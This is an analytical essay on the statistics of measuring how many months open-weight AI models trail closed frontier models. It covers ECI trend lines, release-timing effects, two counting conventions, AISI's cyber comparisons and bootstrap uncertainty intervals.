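In May CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method. The fullest one it has published since appears to be a one-page appendix to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). The appendix defines a frontier model as one that scores higher than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI fits the trend line only to frontier models from o1 onwards, because that is when frontier models began to reason before answering.

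The appendix also describes the shaded area around each line, a 95% Working–Hotelling band. If the trend is straight, the band contains the whole true line with 95% confidence. The band can also be used to put an interval on a lag. A horizontal line at the follower's score enters the band on one date and leaves it on another, and the lag can start anywhere between the two. The interval then has to be widened to account for error in the follower's own score.

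CAISI doesn't report such an interval, but one can be calculated for the 13 record-holders on the ECI. At Kimi K2.6's score, it extends about 0.9 points, or 23 days, on either side of the line. Kimi K2.6's own 90% interval in the September data runs from 149.37 to 152.57, which would put its lag between 6.3 and 9.0 months. Uncertainty in the follower's score is therefore a larger source of error than uncertainty in the line's position.

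The July report gives no lag in months. It says that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was 6.1 months older, and that its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. The gap between GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 8.5 months, so Chinese models seem to have gained more than two months on American ones. However, some of the gain may come from the change of benchmarks, because the July report lists none for abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest subjects in May.

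Other measures give quite different lags for GLM-5.2. According to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, a Western model with a comparable score on the Artificial Analysis index was about four months old, while the ECI line gives a lag of 8.6 months. These lags differ by much more than the month or so that CAISI's score error corresponds to.

CAISI's next assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), does not estimate a lag. It places Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 and significantly below the latest frontier models. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so its confidence interval is wider than those of the other models.

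Naming a similar model, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, requires no assumption about the slope, but it works only if a similar model exists. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short cyber tasks. Those models came out 8.5 and 5.0 months before it. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how capability rose between the two, which a trend line provides.

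### Time horizons in months

METR's time horizons grow by multiplication, so a trend line for them is straight only on a logarithmic scale. The conversion uses the doubling time instead of a slope:

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon)

If the leader's horizon is four times as long as the follower's, the follower is two doublings behind.

The intervals are wide when converted to months. In METR's table of January 2026, GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480. The upper end is 4.1 times the lower, or about two doublings. METR's correction in March lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, but lowering both ends by the same percentage would not change their ratio. METR's doubling time was 89 days for models since 2024 and 131 days for models since 2023, so the interval spans six to nine months of progress, which is as long as most of the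 published lags.

In an older version of METR's data, which Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-5 has a shorter horizon of 137 minutes, but its interval of 67 to 271 minutes has the same relative width. The data also include an open-weight follower, Kimi K2 Thinking, with a horizon of 54 minutes. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out in November 2025, it was 1.3 doublings behind GPT-5, the best model listed at the time. At the same two doubling times, that is a lag of 3.9 or 5.8 months. The staircase gives 8.4 months, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 56 minutes in February. The interval for Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon, 25 to 98 minutes, again spans almost two doublings.

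As on the ECI, some of this error is shared across models. For example, if METR overestimated how long its tasks take people, every horizon would be too long by a similar factor. The lag should therefore be less uncertain than these intervals suggest, but we can't tell how much less without an interval for the ratio of two horizons.

Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag comes from lines with different slopes fitted to METR's data. Tom's Hardware reports that, by Mozilla's calculation, the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. The lag therefore shrinks by 1.6 months with each doubling. If both trends continued, open models would catch up after 2.75 more doublings, or about 11 months. Doubt about that forecast is a reason to doubt at least one of the slopes, and the 4.4-month estimate depends on both.

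Longer time horizons are even harder to convert into months. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's attempts. That is a difference of more than four and a half doublings. Even at the fast pace of 89 days per doubling, the choice of scoring method would change a follower's measured lag behind GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 13 months.

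## What infrequent releases do to the lag

An analyst who fits a trend line assumes that the leader improved steadily between releases. Without that assumption, the analyst sees each side's capability only on release days. The best open-weight score on the ECI changed on only four days between December 2025 and the end of May 2026, but the measured lag changed every day.

### A lag that grows by one day per day

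Under Epoch AI's daily method, the lag is the time since the last date when the closed frontier was no better than the current best open-weight model. That date stays the same until a better open-weight model comes out, so the lag grows by one day every day. When a new open-weight model overtakes another closed record-holder, the date moves forward and the lag drops overnight.

The next table shows how the lag changed over the four open-weight records, using the exact rule and the scores in the May 2026 table. Before December the record was 145.81, which Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B had set in July 2025.

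| Open-weight release | ECI | Lag the day before (months) | Lag on release day (months) | Lag counted from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 146.46 | 7.5 | 7.5 | o3, 16 April 2025 |
| Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 148.22 | 9.4 | 5.7 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| GLM-5.1, 7 April 2026 | 149.94 | 8.0 | 8.0 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 8.4 | 5.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 |

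The lag started growing again after Kimi K2.6 came out and had reached 6.3 months when Epoch's analysis ended on 28 May. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1 set records without lowering the lag, because neither overtook another closed record-holder (GLM-5.1 just missed GPT-5). With a one-point margin, both would have lowered it, but Kimi K2.6 would not have.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, released four days after Kimi K2.6, is missing from this path because it had no score in May. CAISI judged it about as good as GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 had already passed, so a score for it probably wouldn't have changed the lag.

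The size of each drop depends only on the leader's release dates. Kimi K2.5 moved the starting date forward 113 days, from o3's release to GPT-5's. Kimi K2.6 came out 83 days later and moved the starting date forward another 103 days, to Gemini 3 Pro's release. The lag on release day therefore fell by 20 days, from 173 for Kimi K2.5 to 153 for Kimi K2.6.

A new closed model doesn't change this lag if the follower is already behind. GPT-5.5 Pro widened the score gap by 1.6 points on 23 April, but the lag grew by only one day, as it would have without the release.

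An analyst who measures the lag when a strong open-weight model comes out usually finds it near its lowest point. From 1 January to 28 May, the daily lag averaged 7.0 months. Of this, 6.0 months was the best open-weight model's lag on its release day, and the other month was the time since that release.

Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models covers a longer period, and its daily lag ranges from 4 to 14 months. The lag peaked in May 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model surpassed it for 14 months.

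Chinese developers made a lot of progress during that time. In the May 2026 edition of the scores, Alibaba's Qwen-14B reached 112.37 in September 2023 and 01.AI's Yi-34B reached 117.40 in November. But GPT-4 scored about 126, and the only earlier American record-holder was a much weaker model that Epoch had excluded. Every Chinese model below GPT-4 therefore had the same starting date, and the measured lag grew despite this progress.

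The lag averages seven months but ranges from 4 to 14, mostly because it rises and falls between releases. This range is not a margin of error, and it would be almost as wide if Epoch knew every score perfectly.

### When did the follower really reach the level?

A release shows that a developer has reached some level of capability, but the developer may have reached it weeks earlier. Statisticians call the date the developer reached that level interval-censored, because they know only that it lies between two other dates.

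Kimi K2.5, released on 27 January 2026, scored below 149 on ECI, and GLM-5.1, released on 7 April, scored above it. If an open-weight developer's best model improves gradually during training, open-weight models could have reached 149 on any of the 70 days in between. GPT-5 was the first closed model above 149, so the lag at that level was between 5.7 and 8.0 months. The usual calculation gives 8.0 months because it uses GLM-5.1's release date.

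The leader's date is uncertain for the same reason. The previous closed record-holder, o3-pro, scored 148.13 on 10 June 2025, and GPT-5 scored 150.00 on 7 August. A closed developer could have reached 149 at any time in those 58 days. Combining the two intervals gives:

shortest lag = 7 August to 27 January = 173 days (5.7 months)

longest lag = 10 June to 7 April = 301 days (9.9 months)

The range is 128 days wide, the sum of the two waits between releases. Its extremes are unlikely, because they require one side to have crossed the level at the start of its interval and the other at the end. If each crossing was equally likely on any day of its interval, and the two were independent, there is a 90% chance that the lag was between 6.3 and 9.2 months. This uncertainty would remain even if the scores had no error.

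Other releases can narrow an interval. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.1, had released GLM-5 on 11 February with a score of 146.62. It probably didn't have a model at 149 by then, so it probably crossed that level in the following 55 days. But GLM-5's score isn't evidence about Moonshot or DeepSeek, and either company could have had an unreleased model above 149 at the time.

The public could first download a model at 149 on 7 April, and that date is exact. The interval applies only to the hidden date when developers were first able to build one. Many discussions of the "race" between countries are about when developers could build a model, although the published lags measure when the public could download it.

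Some analysts report part of this uncertainty. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, gives a range for the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Its preliminary ECI score of 155.53 fell between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. Kimi K3 was 5.3 months behind the weaker model and 4.4 months behind the stronger one. Interpolating between their scores gave a lag very close to 5.3 months, because Kimi K3 scored only slightly above GPT-5.3 Codex.

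This range covers only the leader's hidden date, not the error in Kimi K3's score, which had a 90% interval of 153.87 to 158.21. That interval covers both closed models in the May table, which are 1.8 points apart. The range also excludes the 6.1-month lag that scaling01 calculated from trend lines.

On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same method gave a range of 1.2 to 1.6 months. The range is narrow because the two American models on either side of Kimi K3 came out 12 days apart. The trend lines for that index gave a lag of 2.9 months. A narrow range shows that the leader released models often, but it can still be far from the true lag.

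### Finished models that the public can't use

So far, the calculation has assumed that developers release a model as soon as they finish it. In practice they spend time testing it, preparing to serve it to customers and choosing a launch date. If "delay" means the time from finishing a model to releasing it, then

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

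Release delays cancel out if both developers wait equally long, but if the leader waits longer than the follower, the lag between releases understates the lag between when each could build a comparable model.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows how long a leading developer can take to release a model. According to scaling01, who cites the model's system card, Anthropic's employees could use it from 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April as part of its Glasswing project, a delay of 42 days, or 1.4 months. It isn't certain that the employees had the same version. If an open-weight developer took two weeks to release an equally good model, the lag between finished models would be four weeks longer than the lag between releases.

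Nobody publishes these delays regularly, so an analyst can't simply add a correction. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in American labs could add another month to the gap. That is plausible, but the post gives no measurements to support it.

Companies sometimes offer an open-weight model through their own service before they publish the weights, which adds a delay. When AISI wrote its July 2026 analysis, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but planned to release the weights only at the end of the month, about two weeks after the announcement. A lag meant to show when anyone could run the model should use the date the weights are released.

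Some models never reach the public. For example, the May table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "unreleased" and gives it no ECI score.

A withheld model makes a backward-looking lag look too short only if it was the first to reach the follower's current level. Mythos Preview, for example, would score about 161 on the ECI by scaling01's estimate. Kimi K3 scored more than five points lower, and other closed models had passed Kimi K3's score before April, so including Mythos Preview doesn't change Kimi K3's lag.

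The score gap changes much sooner than the lag. When Mythos Preview launched, the best closed model in the May table was GPT-5.4 Pro, with a score of 157.73. Adding Mythos Preview would have widened the gap between closed and open-weight models by about three points that day.

This affects the measured lag later. In the May table, GPT-5.5 Pro was the first closed model to score above 158, on 23 April. Once an open-weight model reaches 158, an analyst who uses the table will measure the lag from 23 April. Measuring from Mythos Preview's launch would add 16 days, and measuring from its first use inside Anthropic would add 58.

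### Two ways to start the clock

Kimi K3's lag depends on which of two published conventions is used. AISI's convention gives 5.3 months by counting from the release of the leader's model that the follower has matched. Epoch AI's gives 4.4 months by counting from the last day that model was still the frontier, which in practice means the release of the next record-holder.

The two lags differ by the length of time the matched model had the highest score. The next table gives both lags for the four open-weight record-holders, again using exact scores from the May table.

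| Open-weight model | Closed model matched | Lag from that model's release (months) | Lag from its last day on top (months) | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 22 |
| Kimi K2.5 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 58 |
| GLM-5.1 | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 9.9 | 8.0 | 58 |
| Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 42 |

The average lag on release day is 8.0 months under the first convention and 6.6 under the second. This 1.4-month difference is nearly as large as the two-month difference between the lags Epoch published under its two match rules, which were four and six months.

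The size of this effect generally depends on how quickly the leaders replace each other. Epoch counted 17 changes at the top of the index between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The May table has nine completed stays from o3 onwards. They lasted between 14 and 61 days, and their median was also seven weeks. Seven weeks is about 40% of a four-month lag.

The time a model holds the record has varied widely. GPT-4 held it for almost a year. GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro each held it for only two weeks in February and early March 2026, so the two conventions will give nearly the same lag for a follower that matches either of them.

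Tiny score differences also affect how long a model appears to stay on top. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.21 points. If it had scored slightly below GPT-5, GPT-5 would have kept the record until Gemini 3 Pro came out, and Kimi K2.6 would have matched GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 Pro. Kimi K2.6's lag from the matched model's release would then have been 8.4 months instead of 6.4, but its lag from that model's last day on top would still have been 5.0 months.

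Both conventions are valid, but they measure different things. The first is the time between the public getting one model and getting a follower's model that is at least as good. The second is how long ago the follower's model would last have been the best in the world. If the follower scored between two of the leader's models, the two lags also bound the hidden date when the leader crossed that score.

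An invented example shows how the conventions and the follower's release schedule together affect the measured lag. Suppose that a follower is always exactly four months behind in what it can build, that the leader releases a new record-holder every two months, and that both release models as soon as they finish them. On average, the leader's last release comes a month before it can build a model at any given level, and its next release comes a month after. The lag on the follower's release day therefore averages five months under the first convention and three under the second. The lag then grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, so its daily average is higher by half the follower's release interval.

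| Follower releases a model every | Daily average, from matched model's release (months) | Daily average, from its last day on top (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 months | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 8.0 | 6.0 |

The follower is equally capable in every row. If it releases models every month instead of every six months, its average lag shrinks by two and a half months, which a reader could easily mistake for faster progress. More frequent releases by the leader shorten the lag under the first convention and lengthen it under the second.

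### AISI's comparison of cyber capabilities

The convention strongly affects AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, each a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release. It compared them with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding software vulnerabilities, breaking encryption or working out what a compiled program does. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need to solve them:

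| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 18 |
| Apprentice (roughly 1–3 years in cybersecurity) | 25 |
| Practitioner (3–10 years) | 19 |
| Expert (10 years or more) | 8 |

Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI used 70 of the 96 tasks in its suite because it had results for older models on those 70. It also ran the full suite with a limit of 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

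GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had about the same average success rate as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, the most cyber-capable models of February. This held at all four difficulty levels. The release dates are 4.3 months apart, which AISI reports as four. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

The second kind of test used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack on its own from start to finish. AISI shows results for one range, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model's result is an average over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

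GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than seven months, but AISI doesn't estimate it.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also notes that a model may stall because it lacks the skill for a particular step or can't keep a long plan going. AISI probably underestimated both open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. It doesn't state a formal match rule for "comparable" performance or give an interval for the lag.

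All of these lags are measured from the release of the matched closed model to the release of the model that matched it. The other convention starts counting when a better closed model replaces the matched one. AISI doesn't say which model first surpassed Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks. But it lists Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps it has seen, so Claude Opus 4.6 had almost certainly lost its lead by 7 April. Counting from that date reduces GLM-5.2's lag from 4.3 months to 2.3. If GPT-5.4 had already taken the lead on 5 March, the lag would be 3.4 months.

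The next table shows the same adjustment for the other comparisons. The adjustment assumes that Claude Opus 4.6 was better than Claude Opus 4.5 on both kinds of test, as AISI's comparisons suggest. The figures in the last column are minimums, because another model could have taken the lead earlier.

| Comparison | From matched model's release (months) | From its last day on top (months) |
|---|---|---|
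| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, narrow tasks | 4.3 | At least 2.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, narrow tasks | 5.0 | At least 2.6 |
| GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, cyber range | 6.7 | At least 4.3 |

AISI's range of four to seven months could thus become roughly two to four months with the same test results. The longer figures suit AISI's purpose better, because defenders' preparation time begins when the closed model comes out. But AISI's four months and the four months that Epoch reported in May are not directly comparable, because they are measured from different starting points.

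AISI also found that the lag had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. More frequent closed releases could explain a small part of this. On the ECI, the average stay at the top fell from 54 days for the four stays that began between April and October 2025 to about 31 days for the five that began between November and March. In the invented example, this drop would shorten a release-to-release lag by about eleven days. AISI's lags shrank by two to three months, so most of the change must have another cause.

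### Large jumps by the leader

When the leader improves in large steps, a small difference in the follower's score can change the lag by months, while a much larger one may not change it at all. Suppose a leader releases models that score 100 on 1 January, 120 on 1 July and 122 on 1 August, and a follower releases its model on 1 October. The table shows the follower's lag under the exact rule, counted from the first day the leader was ahead of it.

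| Follower's score | Lag on 1 October (months) |
|---|---|
| 99 | 9 |
| 101 | 3 |
| 119 | 3 |
| 121 | 2 |

When the follower's score rises from 99 to 101, the lag shortens by six months, because the leader's first model stayed on top for that long. A rise from 101 to 119 is nine times as large but does not change the lag. Each time the follower passes one of the leader's models, the lag drops by the length of time that model stayed on top. The larger the leader's jump to its next model, the more the follower can improve before the lag drops again.

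The first effect was especially large for GPT-4 because it held the record for so long. Its score of 126.19 was the highest from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus came out on 29 February 2024. A follower released on 15 May 2024 would have had a lag of 14.1 months with a score of 126.1, but only 2.5 months with a score of 126.3.

Gemini 3 Pro's jump in November 2025 illustrates the second effect. It raised the closed record from 150.21 to 153.45 in the May table. In Epoch's September data, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored between Gemini 3 Pro and the previous record holder. GLM-5.2 scored a point higher than Kimi K2.6 but came out eight weeks later, so its lag was 6.9 months, compared with 5.0 for Kimi K2.6. The lag kept growing until 15 July 2026, when it reached 7.9 months. The next day, Kimi K3 passed Gemini 3 Pro and several later models, and the lag fell to 4.4 months.

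An analyst who looked only at GLM-5.2 would have concluded that open-weight models were falling behind, and one who looked at Kimi K3 a month later would have concluded the opposite. Gradual progress by open-weight developers could have produced both results.

The jumps AISI saw in April 2026 are likely to cause the same difficulty for cyber capabilities. AISI cautions that GLM-5.2's result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. AISI and CAISI's joint preliminary assessment put Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks and well below the latest frontier models. If that places Kimi K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, its lag on the day it was announced was 5.3 months measured from Opus 4.6's release and 3.3 months measured from Mythos Preview's. A better score for Kimi K3 wouldn't narrow this two-month range unless another closed model lay between those two.

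## How wide the uncertainty on a quoted lag is

Most published lags come without an uncertainty interval, including CAISI's estimate of eight months and AISI's of four to seven months. The main exception is Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate, which put the average lag of open-weight models at 3.5 months and gave a 90% interval running from 1.1 months to 5.3. The average score gap was 7 ECI points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

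The lag interval is wider than the lag itself. If it measures the uncertainty of the average, which isn't clear, open-weight models could have been one month behind or five on average.

### What the October 2025 interval covers

Epoch AI released code with its October analysis but didn't specify in its written methods what it resampled. In its May 2026 analysis, it resampled the benchmark results and treated release dates as exact. If it did the same in October, the interval covers only error in the scores, not uncertainty from the release dates, the list of models or the way of averaging.

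The interval may instead show how much individual lags differed from each other. Llama 3.1 405B came out 33 days (1.1 months) after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Epoch AI rated the two models as level. DeepSeek R1 came out 34 days (also 1.1 months) after o1. The revised R1 of May 2025 scored within a point of o1 and came out 162 days (5.3 months) after it. Each end of the published interval therefore equals the lag of an individual pair of models. An interval for an average would match individual lags to one decimal place only by coincidence.

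Epoch's October interval for the average score gap, 0 to 14 points, also looks more like the range of the gap over time than the uncertainty in its average. The May 2026 interval was only four points wide and covered five months. The October interval covered almost three years and many more releases, which should have made the average more precise. Epoch notes that the gap sometimes closed completely, and in 2023 Llama 2 70B was about 13 points behind GPT-4.

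There are two reasons to doubt the second reading. Scores from 2023 are noisy (GPT-4's interval in the December 2025 data is almost 12 points wide), so a wide interval for the average isn't impossible. Also, by Epoch's count, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. That is far outside the interval, and it fits the second reading only if very few score levels had lags that long.

The two readings give quite different uncertainties. If 1.1 to 5.3 months is the range of individual lags, their standard deviation is about 1.3 months. If the average is taken over eight pairs of models, which is a guess, its standard error is 1.3 / √8, or 0.45 months, and its 90% interval runs from about 2.8 to 4.2 months, not counting any error in the scores.

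### Did the lag grow from three months to four?

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months and called it slightly larger than the three months it had found in October. These two figures don't establish that open-weight models were falling further behind.

Rounding accounts for part of the increase. The October estimate was 3.5 months, which Epoch rounded down to "around 3 months" in its headline. If the May figure is rounded to the nearest month, it could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5 months, so the increase is between zero and one month.

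The averages also weight lags differently. In October, Epoch averaged over score levels, weighting each lag by the number of points it covered. In May, it averaged over days, weighting each lag by how long it lasted. An invented example shows how much the two averages can differ. A leader reaches 100 points at the start of the first year, and a follower stays at 99 all year. During the second year, after reaching 100, the follower gains ten more points, each two months after the leader.

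The same history gives a lag of four months when averaged over days and 2.9 months when averaged over levels. Over days, the lag averages six months in the first year, because it climbs steadily from zero to twelve, and two months in the second. Over levels, one point has a lag of twelve months and ten points have a lag of two.

Averaging over levels and averaging over days sometimes give similar lags. With the May 2026 scores and the exact rule, the average lag from January to May 2026 is 7.2 months over the levels that open-weight models newly reached and 7.0 months over the days. The choice matters most in a period with a long wait, like the one after GPT-4, which the October analysis includes.

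The index also changed. In the October data, o3 scored 144.16 and the first version of Kimi K2 scored 134.84. In the May data they scored 147.27 and 140.60, so o3's lead shrank from 9.3 points to 6.7 although neither model had changed. Both analyses counted statistical ties as matches. Noisier scores make such ties more likely, and the amount of noise may also have changed.

A fairer test uses the same edition of the scores, match rule and averaging method for both periods. The next table does this with the May 2026 scores and Epoch's daily method. It starts on 25 July 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B set an open-weight record.

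| Margin (points) | 25 July to 31 December 2025 (months) | 1 January to 28 May 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

The lag is longer in 2026 at every margin, by half a month to a month and a half. This is better evidence of growth than the two published figures, but still weak. The first period begins on the day of a new open-weight record, when the lag had just dropped, which shortens its average. It also contains only two open-weight record-holders, so one release a few weeks earlier or later could have changed the comparison.

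*How far behind are open models*, which uses individual benchmarks instead of an index, also found that the lag has grown since January 2025. Open-weight models may well have fallen further behind. But Epoch's figures of three months and four months would be equally unsurprising whether the lag had stayed the same or grown by a month.

Judging whether the lag changed between the October and May estimates requires an interval for the change, which is missing. The May estimate of four months lies inside the October interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, but that comparison is not enough because the May estimate has its own error. Epoch gave an interval for the May score gap but none for the May lag.

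### Why 148 days are not 148 observations

The May average covers 148 days, but the daily lags are not 148 independent measurements. With a margin of two points, which gives an average close to Epoch's four months, the daily lags have a mean of 4.3 months and a standard deviation of 0.94. If they were independent, dividing the standard deviation by √148 would give a standard error of 0.08 months and a 90% interval from 4.1 to 4.4.

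This interval is far too narrow, because a reading that equals the previous day's plus one adds no information. The 148 days divide into four stretches, one for each open-weight record-holder.

| Best open-weight model | Days in the period | Average lag over those days (months) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 13 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39 | 4.9 |

The stretches are unequal, so even four overstates the number of observations. A common formula converts unequal weights into an equivalent number of equal ones:

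effective number = (sum of days)² / sum of (days²) = 148² / (26² + 70² + 13² + 39²) = 3.0

The average is therefore about as well supported as an average of three independent lags. The effective number may be below three, because the lags for Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 both start at the release of Gemini 3 Pro.

A bootstrap can take this into account by redrawing whole stretches instead of single days. It draws four stretches from the table at random, putting each one back before the next draw, and averages the lag over all the days drawn. One sample might contain Kimi K2.5 twice, DeepSeek-V3.2 once and Kimi K2.6 once, which gives an average of 3.9 months. Another might leave out Kimi K2.5 and contain Kimi K2.6 twice and DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5.1 once each, which raises the average to 5.0 months.

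Four stretches give only 256 possible draws, so the whole distribution can be calculated exactly. The middle 90% of the averages run from 3.6 to 5.1 months.

| What the analyst treats as independent | 90% interval (months) |
|---|---|
| Each of the 148 days | 4.1 to 4.4 |
| Each of the four open-weight record-holders | 3.6 to 5.1 |

The second interval is almost six times as wide as the first. It is probably still too narrow, because a bootstrap with so few units tends to understate the spread. This bootstrap also keeps all the scores fixed. A fuller version would first redraw the benchmark results and refit the index, as Epoch AI did, and then redraw the releases within each refitted index.

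More releases would reduce this part of the error, but slowly. Halving it would take about four times as many record-holders, or sixteen. Open-weight developers set three new records in the 148 days, and at that pace another twelve would take about 20 months. The lag could easily change in that time, so the longer average would be more precise but less relevant to the current lag.

### Four kinds of range

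Analysts quote lags as ranges for several reasons, and the meaning of a range such as "four to seven months" depends on the reason. The next table sorts four published ranges by why their low and high ends differ.

| Published range | What separates the two ends | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 5.3 months (Epoch, October 2025) | By its label, sampling error in an average | Narrows it |
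| 4 to 14 months (Epoch, Chinese and US models) | The date on which the lag is read | Leaves it the same or widens it |
| 4 to 7 months (AISI, cyber) | Mainly the set of tests | Leaves it the same or widens it |
| 4 or 6 months (Epoch, May 2026) | The match rule | Brings the two closer |

Sampling error is how much an average might have differed by chance. It is the only one of the four that works like a margin of error, and the only one an analyst can assign a probability to without further assumptions about how the cases were chosen.

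Spread over time is how much the measured lag actually changed, like the 4 to 14 months in Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States. Over the 148 days above, the daily lag with a two-point margin ranged from 2.3 to 5.7 months, while the interval for the average was 3.6 to 5.1 months. Another year of data would tend to narrow the interval for the average, but it could widen the range of daily lags and could not narrow it.

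The spread in lags across test suites shows how much the lag depends on what the tests measure. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow cyber tasks and just under seven months behind on AISI's simulated networks. Both figures could be exactly right for their own kind of task. The midpoint of 5.5 months wouldn't be a better estimate of either lag, and running each suite many more times might leave the gap between them unchanged.

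Other tests give different lags. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on a benchmark on assembling IKEA furniture, published in September 2026 and included in Epoch AI's list of publications on open-weight models. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of about 5.7 months from 291 hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

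The Lyptus study also shows that a lag can depend on test settings within a single suite. GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, almost 1.8 doublings, when it could use ten million tokens instead of two million. At the study's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, that equals ten months of progress, nearly twice the lag between open and closed models. The lag would be badly wrong if the two sides were tested with these different budgets.

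Epoch's lags of four and six months come from different match rules, which define different quantities. The difference between them is therefore not random error, and there is no reason to think that the true lag is five months.

### The October 2026 cyber estimate

In October 2026, Barry and Jaeho Lee estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as high on Epoch's cyber index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

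Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* uses an adapted version of the ECI method to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks into such an index. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack. A model that is good at exploiting weaknesses but poor at finding them would therefore do better on the index than on a test that covered both skills equally.

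The estimate is for one open-weight model on one index, so its range doesn't reflect variation over time or across test suites. Epoch doesn't label it a confidence interval in its headline or summary. The range most likely arises because GLM-5.3 scored between two closed models released about a month apart. It would then cover the unknown date when the closed frontier reached GLM-5.3's score, but not any error in the score itself. The range could also come from rounding a lag of about six and a half months.

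Epoch's estimate isn't more precise than AISI's just because its range is one month wide rather than three. AISI's range would also be one month wide if it had reported only its narrow tasks. The two estimates also can't show that the cyber lag grew between July and October, because they cover different open-weight models and different tests. If Epoch started counting when a better closed model came out, as it does in its other analyses, the difference from AISI's four months would be even larger than it looks.

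### An error budget for a lag of four months

The error budget below lists each source of error and its size for an average lag of about four months, like Epoch's from May 2026. The values are rough, and someone with the bootstrap samples could replace several of them.

The random errors come first, as standard deviations.

| Source | Size (months) | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the scores | 1.0 | Epoch's interval of 7 to 11 points for the average gap, converted at 14 points a year |
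| Small number of releases | 0.5 | The bootstrap over four record-holders, slightly widened because there are so few |
| Hidden crossing dates | 0.5 | Assumed: each side was equally likely to reach the level on any day between two releases, and the average contains three independent lags |

If the error in the scores is roughly normal, a 90% interval four points wide implies a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, or about one month at 14 points a year. This is an approximation because the interval is lopsided.

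The budget's row for crossing dates uses the gaps of 70 and 58 days between releases on either side of the 149-point level. If the crossing is equally likely to fall on any day in each gap, the standard deviation is √((70² + 58²) / 12), or 26 days, for a single lag and 26/√3, or 15 days, for the average of three lags. This row applies only if the lag is meant to measure when developers could first build a model at that level, and is zero for a lag between public releases.

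If these errors are independent, their squares add, as they did for the trend line:

√(1.0² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.2 months

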